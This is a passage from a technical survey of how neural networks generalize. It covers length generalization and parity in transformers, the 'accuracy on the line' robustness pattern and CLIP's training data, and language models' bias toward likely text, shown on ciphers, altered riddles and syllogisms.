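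Position encodings mattered for tasks whose C-RASP programs use position. One such task is recognizing an even number of "a"s in a row. A model can do this by checking whether the last position is odd or even, but no C-RASP program can do it without position information. Models without position encodings still generalized on tasks whose programs did not use position.

However, the theorem does not give the threshold $N_0$. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for every C-RASP task. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) points out the resulting paradox that parity has no C-RASP program, but parity restricted to any fixed length does, so the theory predicts success on the restricted version. That prediction has little practical value if training requires impossibly long inputs, and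 *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) reports that some C-RASP tasks do require astronomically long ones.

### Why parity is hard

The sensitivity of a function $f$ on a string $x$, written $s(x,f)$, is the number of single bits that would change the answer if flipped. Average sensitivity is the mean over all $2^N$ strings of length $N$:

$$\text{as}_N(f) = \frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{x} s(x,f)$$

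Flipping any bit of an $N$-bit string changes its parity, so parity's sensitivity is always $N$. Flipping one bit changes the majority only when the vote is nearly tied. With 101 bits, about 16% of strings are split 51 to 50, and flipping any of the 51 bits on the winning side changes the result. All other strings have a sensitivity of zero. The average sensitivity of majority is therefore about 8, compared with 101 for parity.

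High sensitivity is a problem for attention because attention averages its inputs. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $N$ bits, flipping one bit changes its output by only about $1/N$. To compute parity, later parts of the network must turn this tiny change into the opposite answer for every string. Layer normalization, which divides a vector by the spread of its values, can amplify the change enough if the spread is also tiny. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak used it to build a transformer that computes parity, but they found that training did not produce such a solution.

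Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, showed that the amplification also makes the network fragile. If the answers are $+1$ and $-1$, the network is wide and the input is long, then even a minute random change to the weights alters the output by an expected squared amount of at least roughly

$$\frac{\text{as}_N(f)}{N}$$

Flipping one random bit of a string always changes its parity (whether it has an odd number of 1s), but the chance that it changes the majority bit shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. Because parity is so sensitive to single bits, a transformer that computes it sits at an isolated point in weight space, where small changes to the weights cause errors on long inputs. Training is unlikely to find that point, and a solution that is slightly off may work on short strings but fail on long ones.

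Their experiments agreed with the theory. For lengths from 4 to 30, they trained transformers on parity, majority and two less sensitive functions, then slightly disturbed the weights. The damage grew with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude smaller for the other functions and hardly grew. In another test, they trained transformers on only some of the 1,024 inputs of a random ten-bit function. Across all the inputs, the function the transformers learned was less sensitive than the true one.

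Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) strengthened the result in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* by counting strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. They proved that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has many such strings once inputs are long enough. Parity has none, because flipping any bit changes the answer, so the weight settings that compute parity at all lengths have zero volume.

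The same theorem rules out the function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. But Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem concerns very long inputs and does not predict when a particular trained model will start to fail.

### Writing out the steps

A model can compute parity step by step by writing intermediate results in a scratchpad, or chain of thought. After each bit, it writes whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The next step depends only on that note and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays low however long the input is. Zhou and colleagues used a parity scratchpad with labels marking each position, and every model trained on lengths up to 40 was perfectly accurate at length 50.

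The scratchpad's format matters, though. Transformers could already find the most common symbol well, but a scratchpad made even their final answers less accurate. An alternative to scratchpads is to repeat the same layers more times for harder inputs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that this improved length generalization on copying, parity and addition.

In principle, a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can carry out any computation. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked whether it can also learn to do so from short examples. They proved that with a fixed set of tokens and standard position encodings, length generalization is guaranteed only for problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve by doing many operations in parallel. Researchers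 believe that tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements is outside this class.

The difficulty comes from two operations: copying from arbitrary places in the text and finding the latest value of something that has changed repeatedly. Kraus and colleagues addressed the first with signposts, unique tokens that label each position. For the second, they had the model record each change as a pair of old and new values, so it can work out the current value by counting changes. They proved that a transformer with an unlimited supply of signposts can learn to simulate any computer program in a way that extends to longer runs.

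Parity is in TC⁰, so it needs only a suitable format. For the input 1101, the model writes "E O E O", alternating between E for even and O for odd until it has written one more letter than there are 1s. The last letter gives the answer, odd. Small transformers trained with this format on lengths up to 30 still worked at length 60, while those trained with an ordinary chain of thought failed. These results come from the best three runs, chosen partly by their performance on longer inputs, so they show what training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves.

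Larger models had similar problems. Kraus and colleagues prompted three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to evaluate logical formulas and track rearrangements. Signposts generally helped, especially on longer problems, and without them some models did worse than random guessing. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models do.

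*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* notes that larger models and more data do not necessarily improve length generalization. But real models have a limited context window, so a finite set of signposts would be enough for them. A model that can write and run code can also use a program to do the counting, which none of these theorems rule out.

### Architecture, vocabulary and rules

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update an internal state. This suits parity, because the state only has to record whether the count so far is odd or even. In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues published a comparison of 20,910 models of various architectures. According to Rocha and colleagues' summary, the class of architecture predicted which models would succeed outside the training distribution. Even large amounts of data and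 training time did not help models with an unsuitable architecture.

Architecture seems to matter less when the length stays the same and only the combination of tokens is new. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. For example, "cat dog cat, sun moon" should continue with "sun" because the first group follows the pattern ABA, while "cat dog dog, sun moon" should continue with "moon" (ABB).

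They then introduced a shortcut. In the most extreme version, half the tokens appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. A model could then get every training example right by learning which kind of token came third, without comparing it with the first two. At test time, the researchers reversed the roles, so the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well on familiar roles but failed the reversed test. Models with a much larger vocabulary passed it, even though the shortcut worked just as well on their training data. The description-length argument about shortcuts may explain the difference. A list of token roles needs about one bit per token, so it takes about 100 bits for 100 tokens and 10,000 bits for 10,000 tokens, while the rule "compare the third token with the first two" stays the same length.

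Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside networks trained on data without the shortcut. They added the average difference in internal activity between ABA and ABB examples to the activity at the third token. If the network represents the pattern separately from the tokens, this should switch its answer to the one for the other pattern. The answer switched in 5% of cases with a vocabulary of 100 and in nearly all cases with 500 or more. With the small vocabulary, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate to 95%, and much longer training also raised it sharply.

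A plain network with no attention gave similar results, although it took about twice as many training steps to reach top accuracy. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, rather than architecture, is the main cause of such rules. This doesn't contradict the 20,910-model study, because all the prompts for two patterns had five tokens, and a plain network with a fixed number of inputs cannot accept a sequence longer than its input layer.

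### The attention function

An architectural choice can also have little effect on familiar text and a large effect elsewhere. In *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026) trained language models with 124 million parameters on web text and changed only the function that turns attention scores into weights. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others. A sigmoid sets each token's weight separately, between 0 and 1, so a head can attend strongly to many tokens at once. Five versions of the model used sigmoid in between 0 and 12 of the 12 heads in each layer.

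They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The table compares the two extreme versions:

| Text | All softmax | All sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Web text like the training data | 21.26 | 21.79 |
| Tweets | 133.65 | 152.92 |
| Computer code | 14.40 | 11.67 |
| Biomedical papers | 64.29 | 47.24 |
| Scientific preprints | 104.98 | 76.86 |

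A developer who tested only on familiar web text would slightly prefer softmax, but that choice would raise perplexity on scientific preprints by 37%. Across 15 unfamiliar kinds of text, the all-sigmoid model was best on eight and the all-softmax model on three. One of these two models was also the worst on 13 of the 15, so a model that mixed sigmoid and softmax was usually safer when the kind of text was unknown.

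Kang and colleagues suggest that a few words carry most of the information in short, informal texts, which suits softmax, while the relevant information in long technical documents is more spread out. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it does not fit all of them. For example, the all-softmax model did worst on a set of emotional conversations, although the texts were short and informal. The experiment also used only one model size and one training corpus, so the effect may differ in larger models trained on more varied text.

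## How much robustness comes from varied training data

Training on more varied data is a common way to make a model more robust. How much this helps is hard to measure, because a model that is more accurate on familiar inputs usually does better on unfamiliar ones too. Researchers therefore need a way to separate robustness from accuracy on familiar inputs.

### A line that predicts accuracy after a shift

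Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to transformers. They tested each one on held-out data from the training distribution and on data from a shifted one, such as satellite images from later years or a newly collected version of CIFAR-10. Across many models, one accuracy predicted the other almost exactly once both had gone through the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$. This turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The relation is then a straight line:

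$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})$$

Suppose the intercept $a$ is −0.5 and the slope $b$ is 0.8. A model with 84% accuracy on familiar data has a transformed score of 1, which the line maps to $-0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3$, or about 62% accuracy after the shift. A model with 97.7% accuracy has a score of 2, which maps to 1.1, or about 86%. The better model loses 12 points instead of 22, but both models are on the same line, so we would expect the smaller loss from its higher accuracy on familiar data.

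For the new version of CIFAR-10, the line's $R^2$ was 0.997 across 1,060 models. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source only moved it along the line. Even networks trained on 1% of the images stayed on the line.

Effective robustness is a model's height above this line. If $\beta$ is the function that gives the accuracy expected after the shift, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

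$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f))$$

In the example, a model with 84% accuracy on familiar data and 70% after the shift would have an effective robustness of about 8 points.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified explanation of why such different models share a line. In it, each class is a round cloud of points, and a classifier is a flat boundary between two clouds. The shift moves the clouds in a random direction and may change their size and spacing. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction almost certainly runs nearly parallel to any boundary chosen without knowledge of that direction, so the move hardly affects any classifier. The changes in size and spacing affect all the classifiers by the same rule. The explanation also implies that a model can leave the line if its training data contain information about the shift.

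### Why CLIP rose above the line

For years, new training methods produced better ImageNet classifiers, but these did little better on unfamiliar images than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. CLIP was an exception, losing about 6 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a later recreation of the ImageNet test set, where most ImageNet models lost about 12. CLIP differed from those models in its 400 million web images, their captions and the loss for matching the two, so any of these could have caused the smaller drop.

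In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Alex Fang and colleagues separated these causes. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one network on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's.

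The reverse experiment kept varied web images but removed most of the language. A network first learned from about 15 million Flickr photographs without captions, then was fine-tuned on the 11% of those photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions, and its effective robustness was similar. Training with a matching loss on ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness.

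Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to its more diverse training images. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers use web images without labelling them by hand. But the experiments did not show why the web images helped. Their variety might have taught CLIP features that work on any kind of picture, or the images might have included the kinds of picture used in the tests.

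### Taking the sketches out

Sketches are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but they are common on the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) combined the ImageNet training set with about 200 million web images from LAION, a public collection of captioned images. For each sketch in a test set, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than the ImageNet image was.

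Removing close lookalikes of the test sketches cut 8.3 million images from the training data. A CLIP model trained on the rest got 44.8% of the sketches right, compared with 50.2% for one trained on all the images. Based on the trend among models trained on ImageNet, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy would get only about 14% right. Close lookalikes therefore explained little of CLIP's advantage.

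However, deleting the images most like a sketch of a dog can leave plenty of sketches of cats. In a follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in a similarly filtered dataset were still renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. This time they tried to remove all renditions. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to recognize photographs and renditions, and set a threshold at which 98% of the images accepted as photographs were correctly classified. This gave them a training set of 57 million photographs, which they compared with other sets of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

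| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The model trained only on photographs still had CLIP's usual effective robustness on unusual photographs, but much less on renditions. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

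### Generalizing or having seen it before

If varied data teach a model features that work in any style, removing one style from the training data should do little harm, and the model should cope with styles it has never seen. If the model is mainly good at styles it has seen, removing one should do a lot of harm, and the model should not be robust to kinds of images missing from the web, such as those from a new kind of medical scanner.

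For whole styles, the results mostly support the second view. But 17.8% is far better than chance with so many classes, so the models must have learned something from photographs that also applied to renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Models seem to learn much of what they need to know about objects from photographs, and then learn how drawings relate to those objects from a modest number of renditions.

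This would reconcile the two filtering experiments. After the first filtering, the model could still learn about dogs from photographs and about sketches from sketches of other animals, so a sketch of a dog was a new combination of familiar parts. The second filtering removed one of those parts. The 2023 paper left open whether CLIP combines objects and styles in this way, and neither experiment tested it directly.

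Robustness to unusual photographs may have the same explanation as robustness to sketches. Fifty-seven million web photographs probably include many odd angles and cluttered backgrounds, which the researchers did not filter out. A stricter test would remove those photographs too, but deciding which angles count as odd is much harder than recognizing a drawing.

Adding more varied data does not always lift a model above the line. Miller and colleagues pre-trained networks on ImageNet, then fine-tuned them for other tasks. The networks became more accurate on satellite images but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On wildlife camera photographs, they followed a different line. A possible reason is that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps when a camera is in a new position but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

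### When the line breaks or slopes down

The line is an empirical pattern, and the original study found exceptions. In one task, networks had to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. The $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same directions as the images, as the cloud explanation predicts.

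The slope can also be negative, meaning the models that do best on familiar data do worst after the shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this with the same tissue images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of pretrained networks for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy at the familiar ones up to a point, then fell as accuracy at the familiar ones kept rising.

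This inverse pattern was easy to miss in earlier studies. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary networks at the end of training and combined all the runs, the downward slope vanished and the points formed a vertical band. They also found the pattern to some extent in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. Where it occurs, a developer who picks the model with the best held-out accuracy will pass over a more robust one.

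Wrong labels can also reverse the relation between accuracy before and after a shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading cue for the label. With clean labels, networks that were more accurate before the shift also tended to be more accurate after it. When the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they had memorized all the labels, the relation became negative. With early stopping or other limits on memorization, it stayed positive but was weaker.

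A network can memorize a wrong label only by using details that have nothing to do with the task. These details do little harm while they keep their usual values, but a shift can change many of them at once. In a simplified linear version of the experiment, adding data that included some wrong labels raised accuracy on familiar inputs but lowered it after the shift. The larger dataset contained more errors to memorize, so the classifier depended on more irrelevant details.

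### What a clean line can hide

An upward line seems to suggest that shortcuts are rarely a problem, since a model that gained accuracy through a shortcut should lose it after the shift. But this depends on whether the shift breaks the shortcut. Suppose several models classify animals. Each goes by the background for some share of the images and is 80% accurate on the rest. The background gives the right answer for 95% of training images. The table shows the accuracy of three such models, with invented numbers, in two new places:

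| Share decided by background | Training distribution | Place where background is right 50% of the time | Place where it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 87.5% | 65% | 85% |
| All | 95% | 50% | 90% |

In the first new place, accuracy falls as reliance on the background grows, so the line slopes down. In the second, accuracy rises with that reliance, so the model that ignores the animals would rank best in a test there, even though its accuracy drops by 5 points.

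In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many standard benchmarks can't reveal whether a model relies on misleading cues. They derive the conditions a shift must meet to reveal this, and show that under those conditions there is no longer a strong linear correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed that correlation. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of what such tests can miss. A model learned to recognize collapsed lungs partly by the chest tube that doctors insert after making the diagnosis, so it could miss the untreated patients who most needed help.

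This is a convincing objection to using an upward line as evidence that models do not rely on shortcuts. The benchmarks are still useful, because many real shifts leave the shortcuts mostly intact, and in those cases the line predicts performance well.

A single dataset can also contain both situations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched existing test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy before the shift did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. In a dataset of drawings and photographs of objects, the largest such subset was only 6% of the total.

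The search was designed to find negative correlations and might have found them by chance, so the researchers chose the examples with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets of the data and was almost absent in the hardest examples, so difficulty alone did not explain the result. The selected X-rays included more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. A hospital could adopt a model with a better overall score and get worse results for those patients.

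### Current vision-language models and robots

Modern vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have usually trained on far more varied data than an ImageNet classifier, but they still differ greatly in which cues mislead them. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked open models whether particular objects were present in photographs. Some questions were about random objects, and others were about objects that the scene suggested but did not always contain, such as a remote control in a room with a television. Across 18 models, how a model ranked on random-object errors was almost unrelated to how it ranked on reporting suggested objects that were absent (rank correlation −0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

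To measure how much a model relied on the scene, they erased an object from a photograph, left its usual companions in place and asked whether the object was there. They then subtracted the model's error on a question about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. The model's expected error in a new setting is

$$\text{error} = \text{error on ordinary questions} + \text{reliance} \times \text{share of misleading questions}$$

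or a sum of such terms if there are several cues. This is the same arithmetic as in the animal example. A model with slightly more errors on ordinary questions can be the better choice if it relies less on a cue that often misleads.

Mohammad and Younis used the formula to choose models for new images on which 80% of the questions were misleading. On two image collections, the chosen models had an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when they chose by ordinary error alone. The method did not help on a third collection, although they had predicted that it would. A separate measure of reliance on written words closely predicted which models a misleading sticker on an object would fool. Models that relied heavily on the scene did not reliably depend on text as well, so a test for one weakness is a poor guide to the other. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that robustness to corrupted images did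 not simply follow from the number of parameters, so using a larger model is not a dependable solution.

A robot experiment suggests that varied data alone is not enough to make a model robust. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. Two existing models did better than a new method, DILL, under the original conditions. When the visual conditions changed, their average success fell by 37.6 and 52.3 percentage points, while DILL's fell by 12.5. DILL trains on artificially altered images and also learns to predict what comes next in a form that should not depend on the scene's appearance.

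The researchers then trained a basic model on the same altered images, using only behaviour cloning, which means reproducing the actions in recorded demonstrations. DILL did better than this model under all four visual changes they tested: camera position, sensor noise, background and lighting. The altered images therefore cannot account for all of DILL's robustness, and the training objective probably explains much of the difference between the two models.

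## What predicting human text does to answers on unusual tasks

Pre-training teaches a language model to imitate human writing. If people continue a text in various ways with frequencies $p$, and the model gives those continuations probabilities $q$, its average loss is

$$H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the writers are, and no model can reduce it. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the human frequencies. Suppose that after a certain sentence opening, a fifth of the texts name Sydney as the capital of Australia. The model with the lowest loss outputs "Sydney" a fifth of the time after that opening, even if other texts show that the capital is Canberra.

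A perfect predictor of human text would copy human mistakes. Real models can also fail at tasks people find easy, because when their predictions are uncertain, they tend to produce text that is likely in general.

### How likely text beats the right answer

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) explains the second kind of error with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to how well the output accounts for the input, multiplied by how common the output is in ordinary text.

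$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$$

One of their test sentences, written in a simple cipher, decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose the coded letters favour "owl" over "own" by 100 to 1, as far as the model can tell, but ordinary text favours "own" by 1,000 to 1. The odds of the wrong answer against the right one are then

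$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1000}{1} = 10$$

so the wrong answer wins by 10 to 1. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did in fact answer "own".

Someone who had mastered the cipher would know that the coded letters rule out "own", so the word's frequency would not matter. A model is less certain of the cipher, so frequency still affects its answer. If training improved the model until the letters favoured "owl" by 10,000 to 1, the right answer would be 10 times as likely as "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that training should make a network behave roughly as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it. These errors also differ from wrong guesses at an unknown birthday, because here the input contains everything needed to find the answer.

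### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". People on web forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers.

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in rot-13. The likely sentences came from a news site. To make unlikely ones, they replaced some words with others that fitted the grammar but not the context, then shuffled most of the word order. The same decoding method works for both kinds of sentence, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time on the likely ones and 13% on the unlikely ones. Other tasks with a fixed procedure gave similar results:

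| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin back into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

GPT-4 also did better on more common versions of a task. It decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others. It sorted words with 80% accuracy in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order appear about equally often on web pages, and GPT-4's accuracies were 82% and 80%. It is therefore unlikely that GPT-4 did worse on reverse alphabetical order simply because reversing an order is harder.

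The errors had the form that Bayes' rule predicts. In rot-13, where GPT-4 had some skill, its wrong answers were usually close to the right ones. With a shift of 10, it sometimes produced famous text unrelated to the input, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated several of these tests on OpenAI's o1. It was an early reasoning model, which means developers trained it by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more before giving an unlikely answer.

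Rare versions of tasks were much less of a problem for o1 than for GPT-4. GPT-4 scored only 3% at forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first, whereas o1 scored 99.9%. But the difference between common and rare versions came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word began with "i", o1 was worse at sorting the words in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order.

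Working step by step gives the model better evidence about the right answer, which would explain the improvement. It does not remove the bias toward likely text, because the chain of thought is also text that the model generates. Models have improved greatly since 2024 and would probably find these ciphers much easier, so a new test would need harder tasks to reveal any remaining effect.

### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

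Another way to test a model is to keep a familiar task and change one of its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) did this with two-digit addition, using bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 instead of base 10. Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, so 27 + 15 is 44, but in ordinary text the answer is usually 42. The researchers also checked whether each model could give the next number in each base, to distinguish arithmetic errors from misunderstanding the question.

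*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes tests of GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on the full set of 11 altered tasks. The models showed some general ability but often relied on procedures that did not carry over to the altered versions. A drop in accuracy does not by itself prove that a model is reciting, since most people would also be slower and less accurate at arithmetic in base 8.

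For simple problems, the effect of the base has shrunk. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every number puzzle in an experiment that varied the base. Some smaller models still have trouble with longer calculations. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. The models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. Of the four combinations of base and operation, base-7 multiplication had the worst results, with an average of 40% of problems unsolved after all 32 attempts.

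One model with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt, but 98% within 32 attempts. It could usually produce the right answer, but rarely did so first. The models tested were open and mostly small, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

Altered riddles separate models from people more clearly. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to "Monday", so that no trick is needed. They made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all without extended thinking. They also gave a few riddles each to 100 adults.

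| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from treating the riddle as if it had a trick when it had none. People tended to make the opposite mistake, so the models had not copied this one from them. Text prediction is a better explanation. A passage that begins like a famous riddle nearly always continues with the famous solution, so the riddle's wording acts as a shortcut to that solution.

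To measure memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that the models are behaving rationally, because nearly every text that looks like a riddle may contain a trick. Expecting a trick is reasonable in that case, but the word "Monday" should have been enough to overturn the expectation. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did switch to the literal answer, so training on human text does not make the failure inevitable.

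Extended thinking would probably reduce the errors without removing them. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered ones. Prompting the models to think in a structured way reliably helped but did not close the gap.

A good score on a classic test of human error may reveal little about how a model reasons. In one such test, people read about a woman and often judge it more probable that she has a certain job and belongs to an activist group than that she has the job. This is impossible, because everyone who has the job and belongs to the group also has the job. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave this problem to Jev, an AI decision model, which answered correctly 500 times out of 500. On an edited version with the same logic, Jev was wrong 500 times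 out of 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Published discussions of the original problem usually explain the right answer, so Jev may have learned that answer without learning the rule behind it.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found a similar weakness more broadly. Recent models performed markedly differently on standard probability exercises than on counterintuitive ones.

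### Believable conclusions and invalid arguments

Some model errors resemble human ones. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, but people often judge it by whether the conclusion is believable, a tendency known as belief bias. They tend to accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", which is invalid. They also tend to reject "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk", which is valid despite its false first premise.

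*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and models on reasoning tasks and found that both did significantly better when the content supported the logic. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a 2025 study by Kim and others looked inside the networks and found that models learn ways of reasoning that are independent of content, but that these are entangled with their knowledge of the world.

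*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) measured the bias in 14 newer models as how much more accurate each model was on arguments where logic and believability agree than on arguments where they conflict. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. It was below 2 points for the four most accurate models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, but 46.9 points for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

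The largest differences exaggerate the influence of belief. The test included many arguments made of nonsense words and counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, most cases where logic and believability agreed were invalid arguments, while most conflicting cases were valid. A model that labeled every argument invalid, regardless of content, would get 64 of the 82 agreeing cases right but only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones, which would look like a belief bias of about 52 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B rejected about 84% of the valid arguments, which accounts for most of its score.

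The low bias scores are more trustworthy, because a model that answers correctly 99% of the time can show almost no bias of any kind. So belief bias on short arguments had nearly disappeared from the best models by late 2025.

The bias toward judging arguments by their plausibility can return when the task is more complicated or the model is weaker. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step answers often contained the same bias as direct ones, even with a prompt to ignore plausibility. The written reasoning looked logical but treated implausible conclusions as invalid.

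*DERELAB* (2026) tested a related habit, confirmation bias, by giving models evidence against what they had accepted. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. GPT-5.1 had a bias score of 0.94 on problems with conflicting sources and chains of exceptions, but 0.25 on simpler problems. GPT-5-mini's score dropped from 0.67 to almost zero. Extended thinking also suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, an open model.

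### Which human biases models reproduce

Six models tested in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) showed only some of the biases found in people, which suggests that they do not simply copy human judgment. Of 16 effects that had appeared in a human sample, each model reproduced between 5 and 11. In one task, the best strategy is to pick the more probable option every time. Only 30% of people did this, but all six models did. In a test of the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it, five of the six models leaned the opposite way from people.

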